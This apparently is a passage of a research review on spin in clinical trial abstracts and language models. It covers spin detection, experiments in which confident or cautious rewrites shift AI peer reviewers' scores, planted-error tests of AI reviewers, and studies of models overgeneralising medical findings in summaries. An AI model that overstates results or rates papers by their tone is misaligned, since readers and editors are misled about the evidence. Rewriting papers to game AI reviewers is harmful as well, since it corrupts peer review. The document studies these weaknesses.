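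The method detects spin only when it hides a trial's failure. It flagged ten of the 104 negative trials, whereas surveys of similar trials usually find spin in more than half of abstracts. Many conclusions admit that the main test failed and then stress something favourable. A model can correctly classify such a trial as negative, so the method misses the spin, though the same conclusion might still raise a rating of the treatment's benefit.

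These errors also have a different cause from those made by the models Yun and colleagues tested. In most of the ten cases, o1 had not been given a fact it needed, and it answered correctly once it had the whole abstract. The newer models that Windisch tested classified 96% to 97% of the full abstracts correctly, including 96% to 98% of the negative ones. Current models can evidently tell from nearly any such abstract whether the trial met its primary outcome. This does not show that their ratings of the treatment are sound, because Yun and colleagues asked a vaguer question, whether the treatment would benefit patients. That question leaves more room for the wording to influence the answer.

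### Counting spin with a model

If models can detect spin, researchers could use them to survey far more abstracts than people can code by hand. Perlis (2025), in *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 Turbo to assess 663 abstracts of randomised trials and meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of several trials) published in three leading psychiatric journals from 2013 to 2023. The model found possible or probable spin in 296 (44.6%). The rate was 47.7% for studies of medication, 45.0% for psychotherapy and 35.7% for other treatments. The odds of spin fell by about 8% with each later year of publication.

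Perlis first tested the model on 60 "gold-standard" abstracts, scoring each one four times. The model was right in 230 of the 240 ratings, and all ten errors were false positives on neutral abstracts. The article cites the SPIIN paper as the source of the abstracts, and SPIIN has 30 pairs, so this is almost certainly the set that Yun and colleagues used. The two validations are therefore not independent evidence that models can detect spin, because they share any weakness of the set, including its age and the regular phrasing of the neutral versions.

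The test also looks more precise than it is. Perlis gives a 95% confidence interval of 98% to 100% for the share of spun abstracts that the model catches, but calculates it by counting repeated ratings of the same abstract as separate evidence. The test included only 30 spun abstracts, and catching all 30 is compatible with a true rate as low as 88%.

False alarms matter more for the count of 296. If the model wrongly flags about 8% of neutral abstracts, as it did in the test, the standard correction is:

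true rate = (0.446 − 0.083) / (1 − 0.083) ≈ 0.40

The corrected figure of about 40% assumes that the model wrongly flags psychiatric abstracts as often as it did the abstracts in the test. That is doubtful, because the test contained only cancer trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes, while the psychiatric sample also included successful trials and meta-analyses. An enthusiastic conclusion is often justified when a trial succeeds, and the test did not measure whether the model can distinguish justified enthusiasm from spin. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the psychiatric abstracts without spin, the true rate of spin would be about 31%.

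GPT-4 Turbo flagged spin in 43.5% of the psychiatric trial abstracts. In the two surveys of randomised trials that did not select for nonsignificant results, human coders found spin in only 9.6% and 22.9% of abstracts. Psychiatry may have more spin than other fields, or the model may have overestimated it, as Perlis acknowledges. Having people code a random sample of perhaps 100 of the 663 abstracts would help decide between these explanations.

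Finding outcome switching requires comparing a trial's planned outcome with the one it reports. Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, tested one step of this comparison, deciding whether two descriptions refer to the same outcome. This step requires medical knowledge. For example, "glycaemic control" is an acceptable match for a planned HbA1c measurement, a blood test for long-term sugar levels, but "systolic BP" is not a full match for "blood pressure" because it covers only one of the two usual readings.

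Three small open models voting together classified 90% of 2,496 pairs correctly. Always answering "different" would have scored 79%, so it is more informative that the models found 79% of the true matches and that 76% of the matches they reported were correct. Older language models trained specifically for the task did better, although on a somewhat easier version of the data. A recurring error was accepting as a match an outcome that the article had reported only in part. A stricter instruction reduced this error, but it made Llama 3 8B reject so many pairs that it found only a third of the true matches.

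The models Ajdovec and colleagues used have at most 8 billion parameters and are well behind current ones, so their accuracy is weak evidence of what is possible now. The models also worked from outcomes that people had already picked out of the articles. A complete tool would have to find the planned outcome in a registry or protocol and the reported one in the article before comparing them, and an error at any of these steps could make it miss a switched outcome or produce a false accusation.

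## AI reviewers scoring the same research in different wording

The spun and neutral abstracts that Yun and colleagues used differ in some of their facts, so they can't show how much of a model's response comes from wording alone. Experiments on AI peer review come closer to isolating the effect of wording. Researchers have a language model rewrite a finished paper without changing the methods or results, then compare the scores that AI reviewers give each version. Most of the rewritten papers are about machine learning, and they seldom have a primary outcome or report harms to patients, so the results bear only indirectly on clinical trials.

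### Six features of rhetoric

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, sampled 120 papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. They took 20 papers from each of six bands of human ratings, from very weak to very strong, and removed the authors' names. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each rewrote every paper twelve times, changing one of six features in one of two directions each time, which produced 2,880 manuscripts. For novelty, for example, the positive version stated supported claims more assertively and the negative version stated them more cautiously.

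Five AI reviewers (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5) rated the manuscripts from 1 to 10 without knowing which version they were reading. Li and colleagues compared each rating with the same model's rating of the original paper. The reviewers were given standard instructions and, separately, stricter ones that a later section covers. The table shows the average change in the overall rating.

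| Feature | Positive version, both sets of instructions | Negative version, both sets | Positive version, standard only | Negative version, standard only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | +0.29 | −0.30 | +0.20 | −0.26 |
| Novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | +0.13 | −0.34 |
| Scope | +0.14 | −0.29 | +0.15 | −0.27 |
| Prominence of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | +0.16 | +0.05 |
| Technical formality | +0.14 | +0.03 | +0.13 | +0.03 |
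| Vocabulary and syntax | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.04 | 0.00 |

Evidence framing had the largest effect. The positive versions emphasized more strongly the comparisons and patterns the paper already reported, and the negative versions gave less emphasis to the method's advantage over competing methods. Scope framing, which presents the findings as applying broadly or only to the settings tested, had a somewhat smaller effect.

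Making the vocabulary more sophisticated or simpler barely changed the scores. Those manuscripts went through the same rewriting process as the others, so on average, having a language model rewrite a paper does not by itself shift its score much.

Li and colleagues also counted how often a reviewer gave a paper a score of at least 6, which they treat as a weak accept. Positive versions reached that score more often than negative ones, by 13 percentage points for evidence framing, 12 for novelty and 9 for scope. These gaps are between a positive rewrite and a negative one, so an author who only made an ordinary paper more assertive would gain less.

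The effect of rewriting differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show. Under the standard instructions, Claude Sonnet 5 rated the rewritten papers 0.22 points below the originals on average, regardless of the direction of the rewriting, while Qwen 3.5 Flash rated them 0.11 points above. The effect also depended on which model did the rewriting. Positive evidence framing added 0.32 points when Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the papers and only 0.08 when GPT-5.5 did.

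Rewriting tended to raise the scores of papers that an AI reviewer had first rated low and reduce the scores of those it had rated high. Under the standard instructions, positive evidence framing added 1.05 points to papers first rated 1 to 3 and subtracted 0.19 points from those first rated 8 to 10. Much of this is probably noise, because a model's rating varies from one reading to the next, and an unusually low rating will usually be followed by a higher one even if the paper hasn't changed. When Li and colleagues grouped the papers by their human ratings instead, papers with higher human ratings were neither more nor less sensitive to the rewriting.

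The largest gap between positive and negative versions is about 0.6 points, far below the average spin effect of 3.38 that Yun and colleagues measured with cancer abstracts. Several differences between the studies could explain this. The rewrites were meant to keep the facts the same, and the reviewers were newer models that had the whole paper and rated its quality instead of a drug's benefit. The two studies can't show which difference matters most, but they suggest that 3.38 is a poor estimate of how far wording alone would move a current AI reviewer's score.

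### How the rewrites relate to spin

Three of the six features resemble types of spin from the medical surveys. Assertive claims of novelty are close to hype, and broad scope is close to extrapolation. Emphasis on favourable comparisons resembles a milder form of selective reporting, or of stressing a secondary outcome. The other three features concern organisation, formality and vocabulary, and have no obvious counterpart.

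The resemblance is only partial, because Li and colleagues told the rewriting models to stay within the evidence. A positive version could strengthen a claim only if the paper supported it, and could widen the scope only as far as the results allowed. If the models followed these instructions, neither version contains spin, since the positive one is confident but accurate and the negative one is more cautious than it needs to be.

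Read this way, the experiment shows that AI reviewers penalised caution more than they rewarded spin. Cautious claims of novelty lowered scores by 0.35 points, while assertive ones raised them by 0.19. Narrow scope lowered scores by 0.29, and broad scope raised them by 0.14. The gain and the loss were about equal only for evidence framing.

Some of the rewrites may have changed the paper's claims as well as its wording. The automatic checks covered citations, equations, figures and code, but not whether each reworded claim still matched the results. If a few positive versions overstated the findings, the reviewers' scores for them would be evidence about spin, but the averages can't separate them from the rest.

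A penalty for caution gives authors a reason to spin, just as a reward for spin would, because either one makes the spun version of a conclusion score higher than the cautious one. Li and colleagues warn that people could use this kind of rewriting to tailor papers to AI reviewers without improving the research.

A direct test of spin would need at least three versions of each paper: a cautious one, a confident one that the results support, and one that overstates the results. A good reviewer should score the first two about equally and the third lower. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) shows how to make the overstated version. One of its planted errors replaces "performs comparably to prior methods" with "consistently surpasses all prior methods" without changing the results.

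Even that design would miss some of the most important types of spin in medicine, because none of the six features involves claiming equivalence from a nonsignificant result, using causal language about a non-randomised study, or leaving out harms. A model could ignore all the rhetoric in Li and colleagues' rewrites and still accept the claim "as effective as" in the fulvestrant abstract.

### The cost of hedging

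*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at cautious wording. The study took 504 papers from the same conference, half accepted and half rejected, and had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of each. The cautious versions contained more hedges, such as "appears", and the confident ones contained more boosters, which are words that signal certainty, such as "invariably".

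All six AI reviewers in the experiment favoured the confident versions, though by very different amounts. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the confident version the higher score 1.3 times as often as the cautious version, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 7.0 times as often. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted only the confident version of 21.0% of the papers and only the cautious version of 2.8%.

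Macharla Vasu and colleagues also rewrote the papers to resemble the English of native and non-native writers, without introducing mistakes. None of the six AI reviewers significantly preferred either version, so they were not responding to just any change in style. In this respect the models may be fairer than people such as the Scandinavian reviewers who favoured a paper when it was in English.

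As in Li and colleagues' experiment, caution seemed to cost more than confidence gained. All six reviewers rated the cautious versions significantly below the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 rated the confident versions significantly above them. Part of this asymmetry comes from the rewriting itself, as the frequency of hedges and boosters shows:

| Version | Hedges per 1,000 words | Boosters per 1,000 words |
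|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Confident | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Cautious | 13.6 | 0.7 |

The cautious versions contained nine times as many hedges as the originals, while the confident versions were close to the originals on both counts. A larger change in wording would produce a larger change in score even if the models treated confidence and caution evenly. This could also explain some of the asymmetry in Li and colleagues' results, if their cautious rewrites changed the original wording more than their confident ones did.

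Hedges seem to matter more than boosters. Inserting hedges into the confident versions lowered the scores significantly for all three models tested. Removing boosters had a smaller effect, which was significant only for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

This is a problem for any effort to reduce spin with AI reviewers, because on this evidence an author who adds the missing uncertainty to a heavily spun conclusion would risk a lower score.

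A reviewer can have good reasons to react to a hedge, though. Macharla Vasu and colleagues illustrate their method with a passage from their own paper. The original describes "preserving" the research content, while the cautious version describes "seeking to preserve" it, so a reader could fairly infer that the attempt may not have succeeded. In the confident version, papers with different styles "invariably" differ in content, a stronger claim than the original makes. Authors know their own work, and a reader can learn something about it from how certain they are, so a perfect reviewer might not give these versions identical scores.

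The experiment also supports the earlier warning about judging AI reviewers by their agreement with people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 most closely matched human ratings of the original papers, with an alignment score of 0.882, compared with 0.835 between human reviewers, but it also had the strongest preference for confident wording. A model that agrees with human reviewers can still be influenced by tone.

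### Soundness and rigour

The clinicians in SPIIN rated trials with spun abstracts as less rigorous, but AI reviewers may not. Li and colleagues had AI reviewers score soundness, presentation and contribution separately. The score gaps for novelty and evidence framing were larger in soundness and contribution than in presentation, where rhetoric might be expected to have most of its effect. The reviewers apparently rated the research itself as better when the wording was confident.

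The comparison with SPIIN is loose, because a careful clinician could find something to object to in its spun abstracts, while the positive rewrites were supposed to contain nothing objectionable. The models that Yun and colleagues tested on the SPIIN abstracts are a fairer comparison. Spin also generally affected the models' ratings of rigour more favourably than it affected the clinicians' ratings.

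Neither Li and colleagues nor Macharla Vasu and colleagues gave their rewritten papers to human reviewers. People might penalise the cautious versions as heavily as AI reviewers do, particularly those with a hedge every 70 or 80 words. These experiments show that wording affects AI reviewers' scores, but not that it affects them more than it would affect human reviewers' scores. A small experiment with human reviewers and 50 of the existing pairs would be a good start. It would need several reviewers for each version, because human ratings of the same paper vary a lot.

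### Novelty claims in published abstracts

Experiments with rewritten papers cover few fields. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) uses a much broader sample of 99,245 journal articles that British universities submitted to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national exercise in which expert panels grade research from one star to four. ChatGPT models had scored the same articles on the REF criteria from their titles and abstracts alone.

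To find claims of novelty, Kousha and Thelwall extracted 30,303 common three-word phrases from the abstracts. A small language model picked out 810 that might signal novelty, and the two researchers independently accepted 282 of them, such as "an innovative approach" and "the first attempt". Of the abstracts, 17.5% contained at least one of the accepted phrases.

Abstracts with such a phrase had higher average scores in all four broad groups of subjects. The difference ranged from 0.080 points in health and life sciences to 0.106 in social sciences, on a scale from 1 to 4. It was larger for originality than for significance or rigour in 30 of the 34 subject areas.

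These differences don't show that the phrases raised the scores. Researchers whose work is original have more reason to call it original, and originality is one of the criteria ChatGPT was applying. "The first randomised trial" of a treatment may be a true description, and then a higher originality score would be correct.

Expert scores for each article would help to settle this, but the REF deleted them, so Kousha and Thelwall had to use the average score of the department that submitted the article. Articles with novelty phrases tended to rank higher under ChatGPT than under this average, which could mean that the phrases influence the model. But if a department submits ten articles and the two most original ones say so in their abstracts, a perfect evaluator that ignored the wording would also rank those two above the department's average.

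Li and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that wording affects scores, because it compares versions of a paper that describe the same research. Kousha and Thelwall show that scores and novelty claims are positively correlated across nearly all of academic research, though the correlation is weakest in the medical group.

Originality may also be the quality that models judge least well. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) had GPT-4o referee papers from two 2024 finance meetings and checked which ones later appeared in the three top finance journals. Papers that the model scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to be published. Its judgements of correctness and exposition accounted for this, while its judgements of originality and significance did not predict publication. Publication depends on human referees, so it is an imperfect measure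 of quality. Still, if a model has little basis for judging originality, the authors' own description can influence its score more.

### Do AI reviewers check the claims?

Confident wording would do less harm if AI reviewers reliably noticed when a paper's methods or results did not support it. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) tested whether they notice methodological problems. Four models reviewed 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Hamroun then planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each article and had the models review them again. The worst model detected 17.0% of the flaws and the best detected 60.5%.

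The models also recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of the 800 reviews (75.6%) of unaltered articles, with rates from 17.5% to 100% depending on the model. A model that always asks for major revision doesn't help an editor find the papers with real problems. Hamroun treats these verdicts as false alarms because the articles had already passed review at top journals. Some of the verdicts may have been deserved, though, since articles in top journals can also contain spin.

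Human reviewers often miss planted errors, so they are a low standard for comparison here. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites an experiment in which peer reviewers found an average of three of the nine errors planted in trial manuscripts. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. The errors differed in difficulty, so these figures can't be used to rank people against models, but they give no reason to think that people would have caught most of Hamroun's flaws.

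King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews of articles were better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. They also cite two smaller comparisons with conflicting results. At *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, while two editors at a cardiology journal, who did not know which reviews were AI-written, rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. However, a review that is thorough and useful to authors can still come with a score that depends on the article's tone.

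AI reviewers do react to gross errors. *SoundnessBench* (2026) replaced the datasets and measures in 100 sound research proposals with ones from an unrelated field. GPT-5.4 approved 77% of the original proposals but only 1% of the altered ones, though models still let through subtler flaws that occurred naturally. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), detection also rose as planted errors became more blatant, but two open models tuned to review machine-learning papers found fewer than 3% of the errors, even in their own field.

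Spin is usually subtle, because each sentence can look reasonable until a reader compares it with the results. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) tested whether automatic reviewers make this comparison. It broke the links between a paper's results, their interpretation and its claims, and used edits that kept the meaning as a control. It found that the reviewers failed to detect the faulty reasoning. Those reviewers are now old, but the errors tested are closer to spin than Hamroun's methodological flaws are.

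Noticing a problem may also have little effect on the score. *PaperAnchor* (2026) changed five numbers in the text of 60 papers so that they contradicted the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, yet the scores barely fell. Quoting a number doesn't prove that the reviewer saw the contradiction, since a review could repeat it in a summary without checking it. In a cruder but clearer test, *PaperAnchor* removed the experiments section and every table. Claude Opus lowered its score by about 6 points out of 100, Claude Sonnet by about 2.5, and Claude Haiku not at all. These reviewers apparently based much of the score on something other than the evidence in the paper.

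In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, created by deleting information from the papers. An unreported harm or a missing primary outcome in a trial report is the same kind of error. Combining several AI reviewers would probably catch more of a trial report's overstated claims, but it can't be relied on to reveal omissions.

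## Which types of spin models are likely to learn from text

Every reviewing system failed on Litvak's planted omissions because the missing information was nowhere in the papers. In the fulvestrant abstract, however, the confidence interval that undermines the claim "as effective as" is in the same sentence as the claim. A model that accepts the claim has the evidence to reject it, so it may have learned this type of spin from its training text.

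Models may learn extrapolation, causal wording, claimed equivalence and hype from text because these are ways of phrasing a finding, which a model could pick up as conventions of medical writing. Outcome switching and omitted harms would mislead a model mainly by leaving out a fact.

### Three routes from text to habit

The simplest way for a model to learn spin is by imitating common wording. During pretraining, a model learns to predict how each passage in an enormous collection of text continues. It bases each prediction on the preceding text, so the relevant figure is how often authors spin a particular kind of result. More than half of the abstracts of trials that missed their primary outcome contain spin, so a model that had learned to predict these abstracts well would predict spin after a failed trial.

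A model can also learn to associate wording with signs of quality. Its training text probably includes citations, news reports, public peer reviews and the names of famous journals. If boldly worded papers attract more citations and praise, the model may treat bold wording as a sign of good research. That would distort its ratings even if it never wrote spin itself.

After pretraining, developers ask people which of several answers they prefer, then train the model to produce more answers like the ones they chose. Someone who can't check a trial can still see whether an answer is clear and confident, so this training could teach a model to drop caveats.

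Each route should leave a different pattern. A model that learns spin by imitation should show it after pretraining alone, overstating results at about the same rate as comparable text. Approval training could push that rate higher than in any of the text. If a model has learned to associate spin with quality, the effect should appear mostly in the scores it gives, and less in the summaries it writes.

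### What the training text contains

Scientists' writing was becoming more promotional long before chatbots. In 2015, Vinkers and colleagues reported a rise in positive words in abstracts, and *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (Qiu, Chen and Li, 2025) cites several later studies with similar findings. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) cites a study of 2,652 articles in *Science*, which found that authors used fewer hedges over time between 1997 and 2021.

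Thelwall also tested whether abstracts are more assertive than the rest of the article. An open model, GPT-OSS 120B, rated how strongly thousands of articles from eight journals stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. The discussion had the lowest average rating in six of the journals, all except those in the humanities and social sciences. The abstract had the highest average in some journals, including *Healthcare*.

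This matters for training because abstracts are usually free to read and many full articles are not. A model trained on the abstract but not the discussion gets the more confident account. The evidence comes from only one publisher and one rating model, and nobody checked the ratings against human ones. The model gave all three ratings in a single answer, so they may partly reflect a general assumption about abstracts. In medicine, Boutron and colleagues' human coders did find a difference in the same direction, with more spin in abstracts' conclusions than in those of the main text.

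Qiu and colleagues provide the best evidence that the text links bold wording to success. They sampled 8,485 machine-learning papers submitted to one conference between 2017 and 2025. For each paper, a model wrote 30 new abstracts from the methods and results alone, in styles from very cautious to very promotional. GPT-4o then judged whether the authors' abstract or each rewritten one made the stronger claims. The analysis gives every abstract a strength π, such that

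P(abstract A makes the stronger claim than B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

An abstract three times as strong as another would therefore win 75% of such comparisons. The competing abstracts describe the same results, so the score measures how boldly the authors wrote, largely independently of how good their results were.

Papers with bolder abstracts later received more citations and media attention, even after Qiu and colleagues controlled for the peer reviewers' evaluations. A model trained on this literature could learn that bold papers are the ones people cite. But the bolder papers may also have been better in ways the reviewers' scores did not capture, and their sample contains no medical trials.

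The study also did not test whether any model had learned the link. Li and colleagues found that AI reviewers tend to score confident wording higher, and Kousha and Thelwall found higher scores for abstracts that claim novelty. Both findings are consistent with models learning the link from text, but approval training could produce the same preference, so the evidence for a learned link is indirect.

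### Text that models helped to write

Models now also shape the text that later models will learn from. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) used changes in vocabulary to estimate how many papers had AI assistance. For 379 words that became unusually common in abstracts after chatbots arrived, they extended each word's 2018 to 2022 trend to predict its frequency without AI.

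The word "these" shows how the method works. It appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, and the earlier trend predicted 33%. Even if every AI-assisted abstract contained the word, AI must have helped with at least

(0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 25%

of abstracts to produce that rise. Combining many words gives a higher and more realistic figure. For December 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers show signs of AI-assisted writing. The figure for full papers is higher partly because a longer text offers more places to use AI. In passages of equal length, the estimates were 67% for abstracts, 68% for discussions and only 32% for methods, so authors seem to use AI most where they interpret their results.

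These percentages measure vocabulary, and a paper with AI-assisted wording may contain no spin. Much of the assistance may be correcting English. In 2025, the estimate for full papers was 72% for countries where most people are not native English speakers and 37% for other countries. The method also assumes that human vocabulary would have continued its earlier trend, which becomes less certain each year as people pick up words from chatbots.

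Other studies do suggest that AI assistance makes the wording of papers bolder. Qiu and colleagues found that rhetorical strength rose sharply after 2023, and that recent abstracts with bolder wording showed more signs of AI use. They attribute most of the rise to AI writing tools, though authors who like bold wording may simply be quicker to use them. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) cites a 17-million-paper analysis that reported a trend towards "hyperbole" in computer science and engineering since 2023.

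A feedback loop would also require newer models to learn from this text. *SciZoom* (2026) hints that they do. It tested models on summarising machine-learning papers from before and after ChatGPT's release. Two older models did noticeably worse on the later papers, while newer models held steady or improved. The newer models may have adapted to the later style, or they may just know more about recent topics. The test didn't measure overstatement, so a loop that strengthens spin is plausible but unproven.

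### What models add when they summarise

A summary shows what a model adds to a text. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They classed a conclusion as generalised if it did any of the following:

- It described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
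- It stated a result in the present tense, which extends it beyond the people studied.
- It recommended an action.

The table shows the percentage of 100 medical abstracts, and of the models' summaries of them, that contain a generalised conclusion. The accuracy request was an instruction to the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Plain request | Accuracy request |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
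| Claude 2 | 19% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

For example, the abstract of a diabetes trial reported that dulaglutide, given weekly at two stated doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people who were receiving certain other treatments or none. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes, and left out the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

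Many of the other changes are much smaller. One summary changed "was associated" to "is associated", which few coders of medical spin would count as spin. Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the evidence supported the broader wording, because they treated any broadening of the original as an error. The percentages therefore overestimate spin, though comparing a model's summaries with the original abstracts is still informative.

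Professional writers added such generalisations less often. For 100 full medical articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in model summaries as in summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch* (interval 3.06 to 7.70). *Journal Watch* employs experts who write for doctors, whereas the models received no instructions about their audience. Health reporters might have generalised more than these experts did.

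Peters and Chin-Yee's data don't establish their conclusion that Claude models did not share the tendency to overgeneralise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries had generalised conclusions twice as often as the abstracts (40% against 20%). The odds ratio from the reported regression is about 2.3, with an interval from roughly 0.95 to 5.5 (p = 0.064). ChatGPT-4.5's rate was only one percentage point higher, at 41%, with an odds ratio of about 2.4 and an interval from 1.01 to 5.8 (p = 0.047), yet the article counts it among the models that overgeneralise. The article treats Claude's nonsignificant result as no effect, and a model could learn to make the same inference from texts like it.

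Imitation of abstracts cannot fully explain the highest rates of generalisation. A model that copied the habits of medical abstracts would generalise in about 20% of summaries, but Llama 3.3 70B did so in 89%. It could have been imitating other text, such as health websites, where the present tense is normal. But the models probably share much of their public training text and still generalise at very different rates, which suggests that developers' choices contribute to the difference.

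Approval training is one such choice, and Peters and Chin-Yee favour it as the explanation for the newer models' worse results. They cite earlier studies in which this training led models to express unwarranted confidence or to hedge less. But they did not compare the same model before and after approval training, and the newer and older models also differed in size, training text and settings. Settings can have a large effect. A lower temperature, which makes a model's word choices less random, reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

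Experts in systematic reviews ranked advice to use a treatment as the most misleading type of spin. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the four older models, when given a plain request for a summary, added a recommendation in 19 of 800 summaries and removed one in 30. Models can therefore broaden a finding without making recommendations more often than the source texts do, although there is no such breakdown for the newer models.

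### How models rate broad claims

A follow-up to the test of summaries examined how people and models read broad claims. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 432 people and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared in a sweeping version ("statins reduce the risk"), a past-tense version and a hedged version. Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was, from 1 to 5.

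ChatGPT-5 rated the sweeping versions 1.05 points more credible than people without advanced degrees did, and DeepSeek rated them 0.69 points more credible. Biomedical researchers rated them 0.24 points less credible than the same group did. Both models also rated the findings as more widely applicable than either human group did.

The models gave high ratings whatever the wording, so this does not show that sweeping phrases raised the ratings. Some of the claims are also well established. Statins do reduce cardiovascular events, so a high rating for that sentence is reasonable from a model trained on the wider literature.

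Another result is closer to a learned preference. Peters and colleagues asked how best to report a significant finding with a medium-sized effect. Of the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6% chose "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified sentence 52% of the time. In one answer it explained that hedging "can dilute the message", though a model's explanation of its choice may not describe the real cause. DeepSeek mostly chose "this study suggests", as people did. Approval training would produce ChatGPT-5's preference if raters liked direct answers, and DeepSeek's choices suggest that training on scientific text does not inevitably produce it.

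### P-values just above and below 0.05

*Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* (McShane, Gal and Duhachek, 2025) came close to directly testing whether models inherit spin, but it used numbers and no spun wording. "Dichotomania" is the paper's word for sorting results into significant and nonsignificant as if these were opposites. McShane, Gal and Duhachek gave 12 models short summaries of invented studies, with p-values from 0.01 to 0.27, and asked each model each question 100 times.

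One study asked models to choose the most accurate summary of a result in which cancer patients in group A lived 8.2 months on average after diagnosis and those in group B lived 7.5. The correct answer is that group A's average was greater, whatever the p-value, because the question is about the people in the study. Most models did well when the answer options began with "Speaking only of the subjects who took part in this particular study". Without those words, several switched to a wrong answer as the p-value rose past 0.05 or 0.10.

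One wrong answer was that the averages were "no different". Across all p-values and instructions, without the clarifying words, Claude 3 Sonnet gave this answer in 1,566 of 3,000 trials (52%), Gemini 1.5 Pro in 770 (26%), GPT-4 Turbo in 588 (20%) and GPT-4o in 110 (4%). This is a clear case of claimed equivalence, because the two averages in the summary, 8.2 and 7.5, are different.

Another question asked whether a future patient would be more likely to recover on drug A, which had cured 52% of patients, or drug B, which had cured 44%. With no earlier evidence about the drugs, the probability that A is better is roughly

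1 − p/2

This gives 97.55% for p = 0.049 and 97.45% for p = 0.051. Nearly all the models nonetheless became much less likely to choose drug A when p rose above 0.05. They mostly switched to "cannot be determined", and said that the drugs were equally good in only 180 of about 36,000 trials. A cautious reader could defend answering "cannot be determined" for both p-values, but not for 0.051 alone.

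Models overreacted to the significance threshold on both questions. But they treated a nonsignificant difference as no difference mainly when they had to describe a result, which is also what the writer of an abstract's conclusion has to do.

McShane and colleagues attribute the models' errors to human text. In earlier studies, academic researchers had made the same mistakes on the same questions. When the models explained their answers, they emphasised statistical significance, and GPT-4o did so even in a few trials where the question gave no p-value. Reminding the models of the American Statistical Association's guidance against relying on thresholds did not help, which is consistent with a learned habit rather than a misread instruction.

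The clarifying words improved the models' answers but had made little difference to researchers' answers, so the match with people is not exact. Textbooks also teach the 0.05 threshold, so the models may not have learned the error from spun abstracts. The 12 models date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may do better. However, OpenAI's o3 Mini, an early reasoning model that McShane and colleagues added later, still changed its answers at 0.05 on the questions about predictions and decisions. Running the questions again on current models would be inexpensive.

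There is much less evidence on causal wording, because Peters and Chin-Yee did not count changes from association to cause. In one of their printed examples, the abstract reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, but ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". In another, DeepSeek summarised a study of weight-loss surgery and kept the phrase "is associated with". Two examples can't show how often the change occurs, but they show that it does occur and that a model can avoid it.

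### Medical models and general models

If models learn spin from medical text, those with extra medical training should have more of it. In a rough comparison based on Yun and colleagues' results, the seven biomedical models detected spin with an average accuracy of 63%, and the eight open general models averaged 64%. On the abstracts from other specialties, the averages were 56% and 58%.

Susceptibility to spin was similarly mixed across medical and general models. The two models with the largest spin effects on the cancer abstracts were AlpaCare 7B, a medical model, and OLMo 2 13B, a general one. On the other abstracts, they were the medical Med42 70B and the general OLMo 2 7B.

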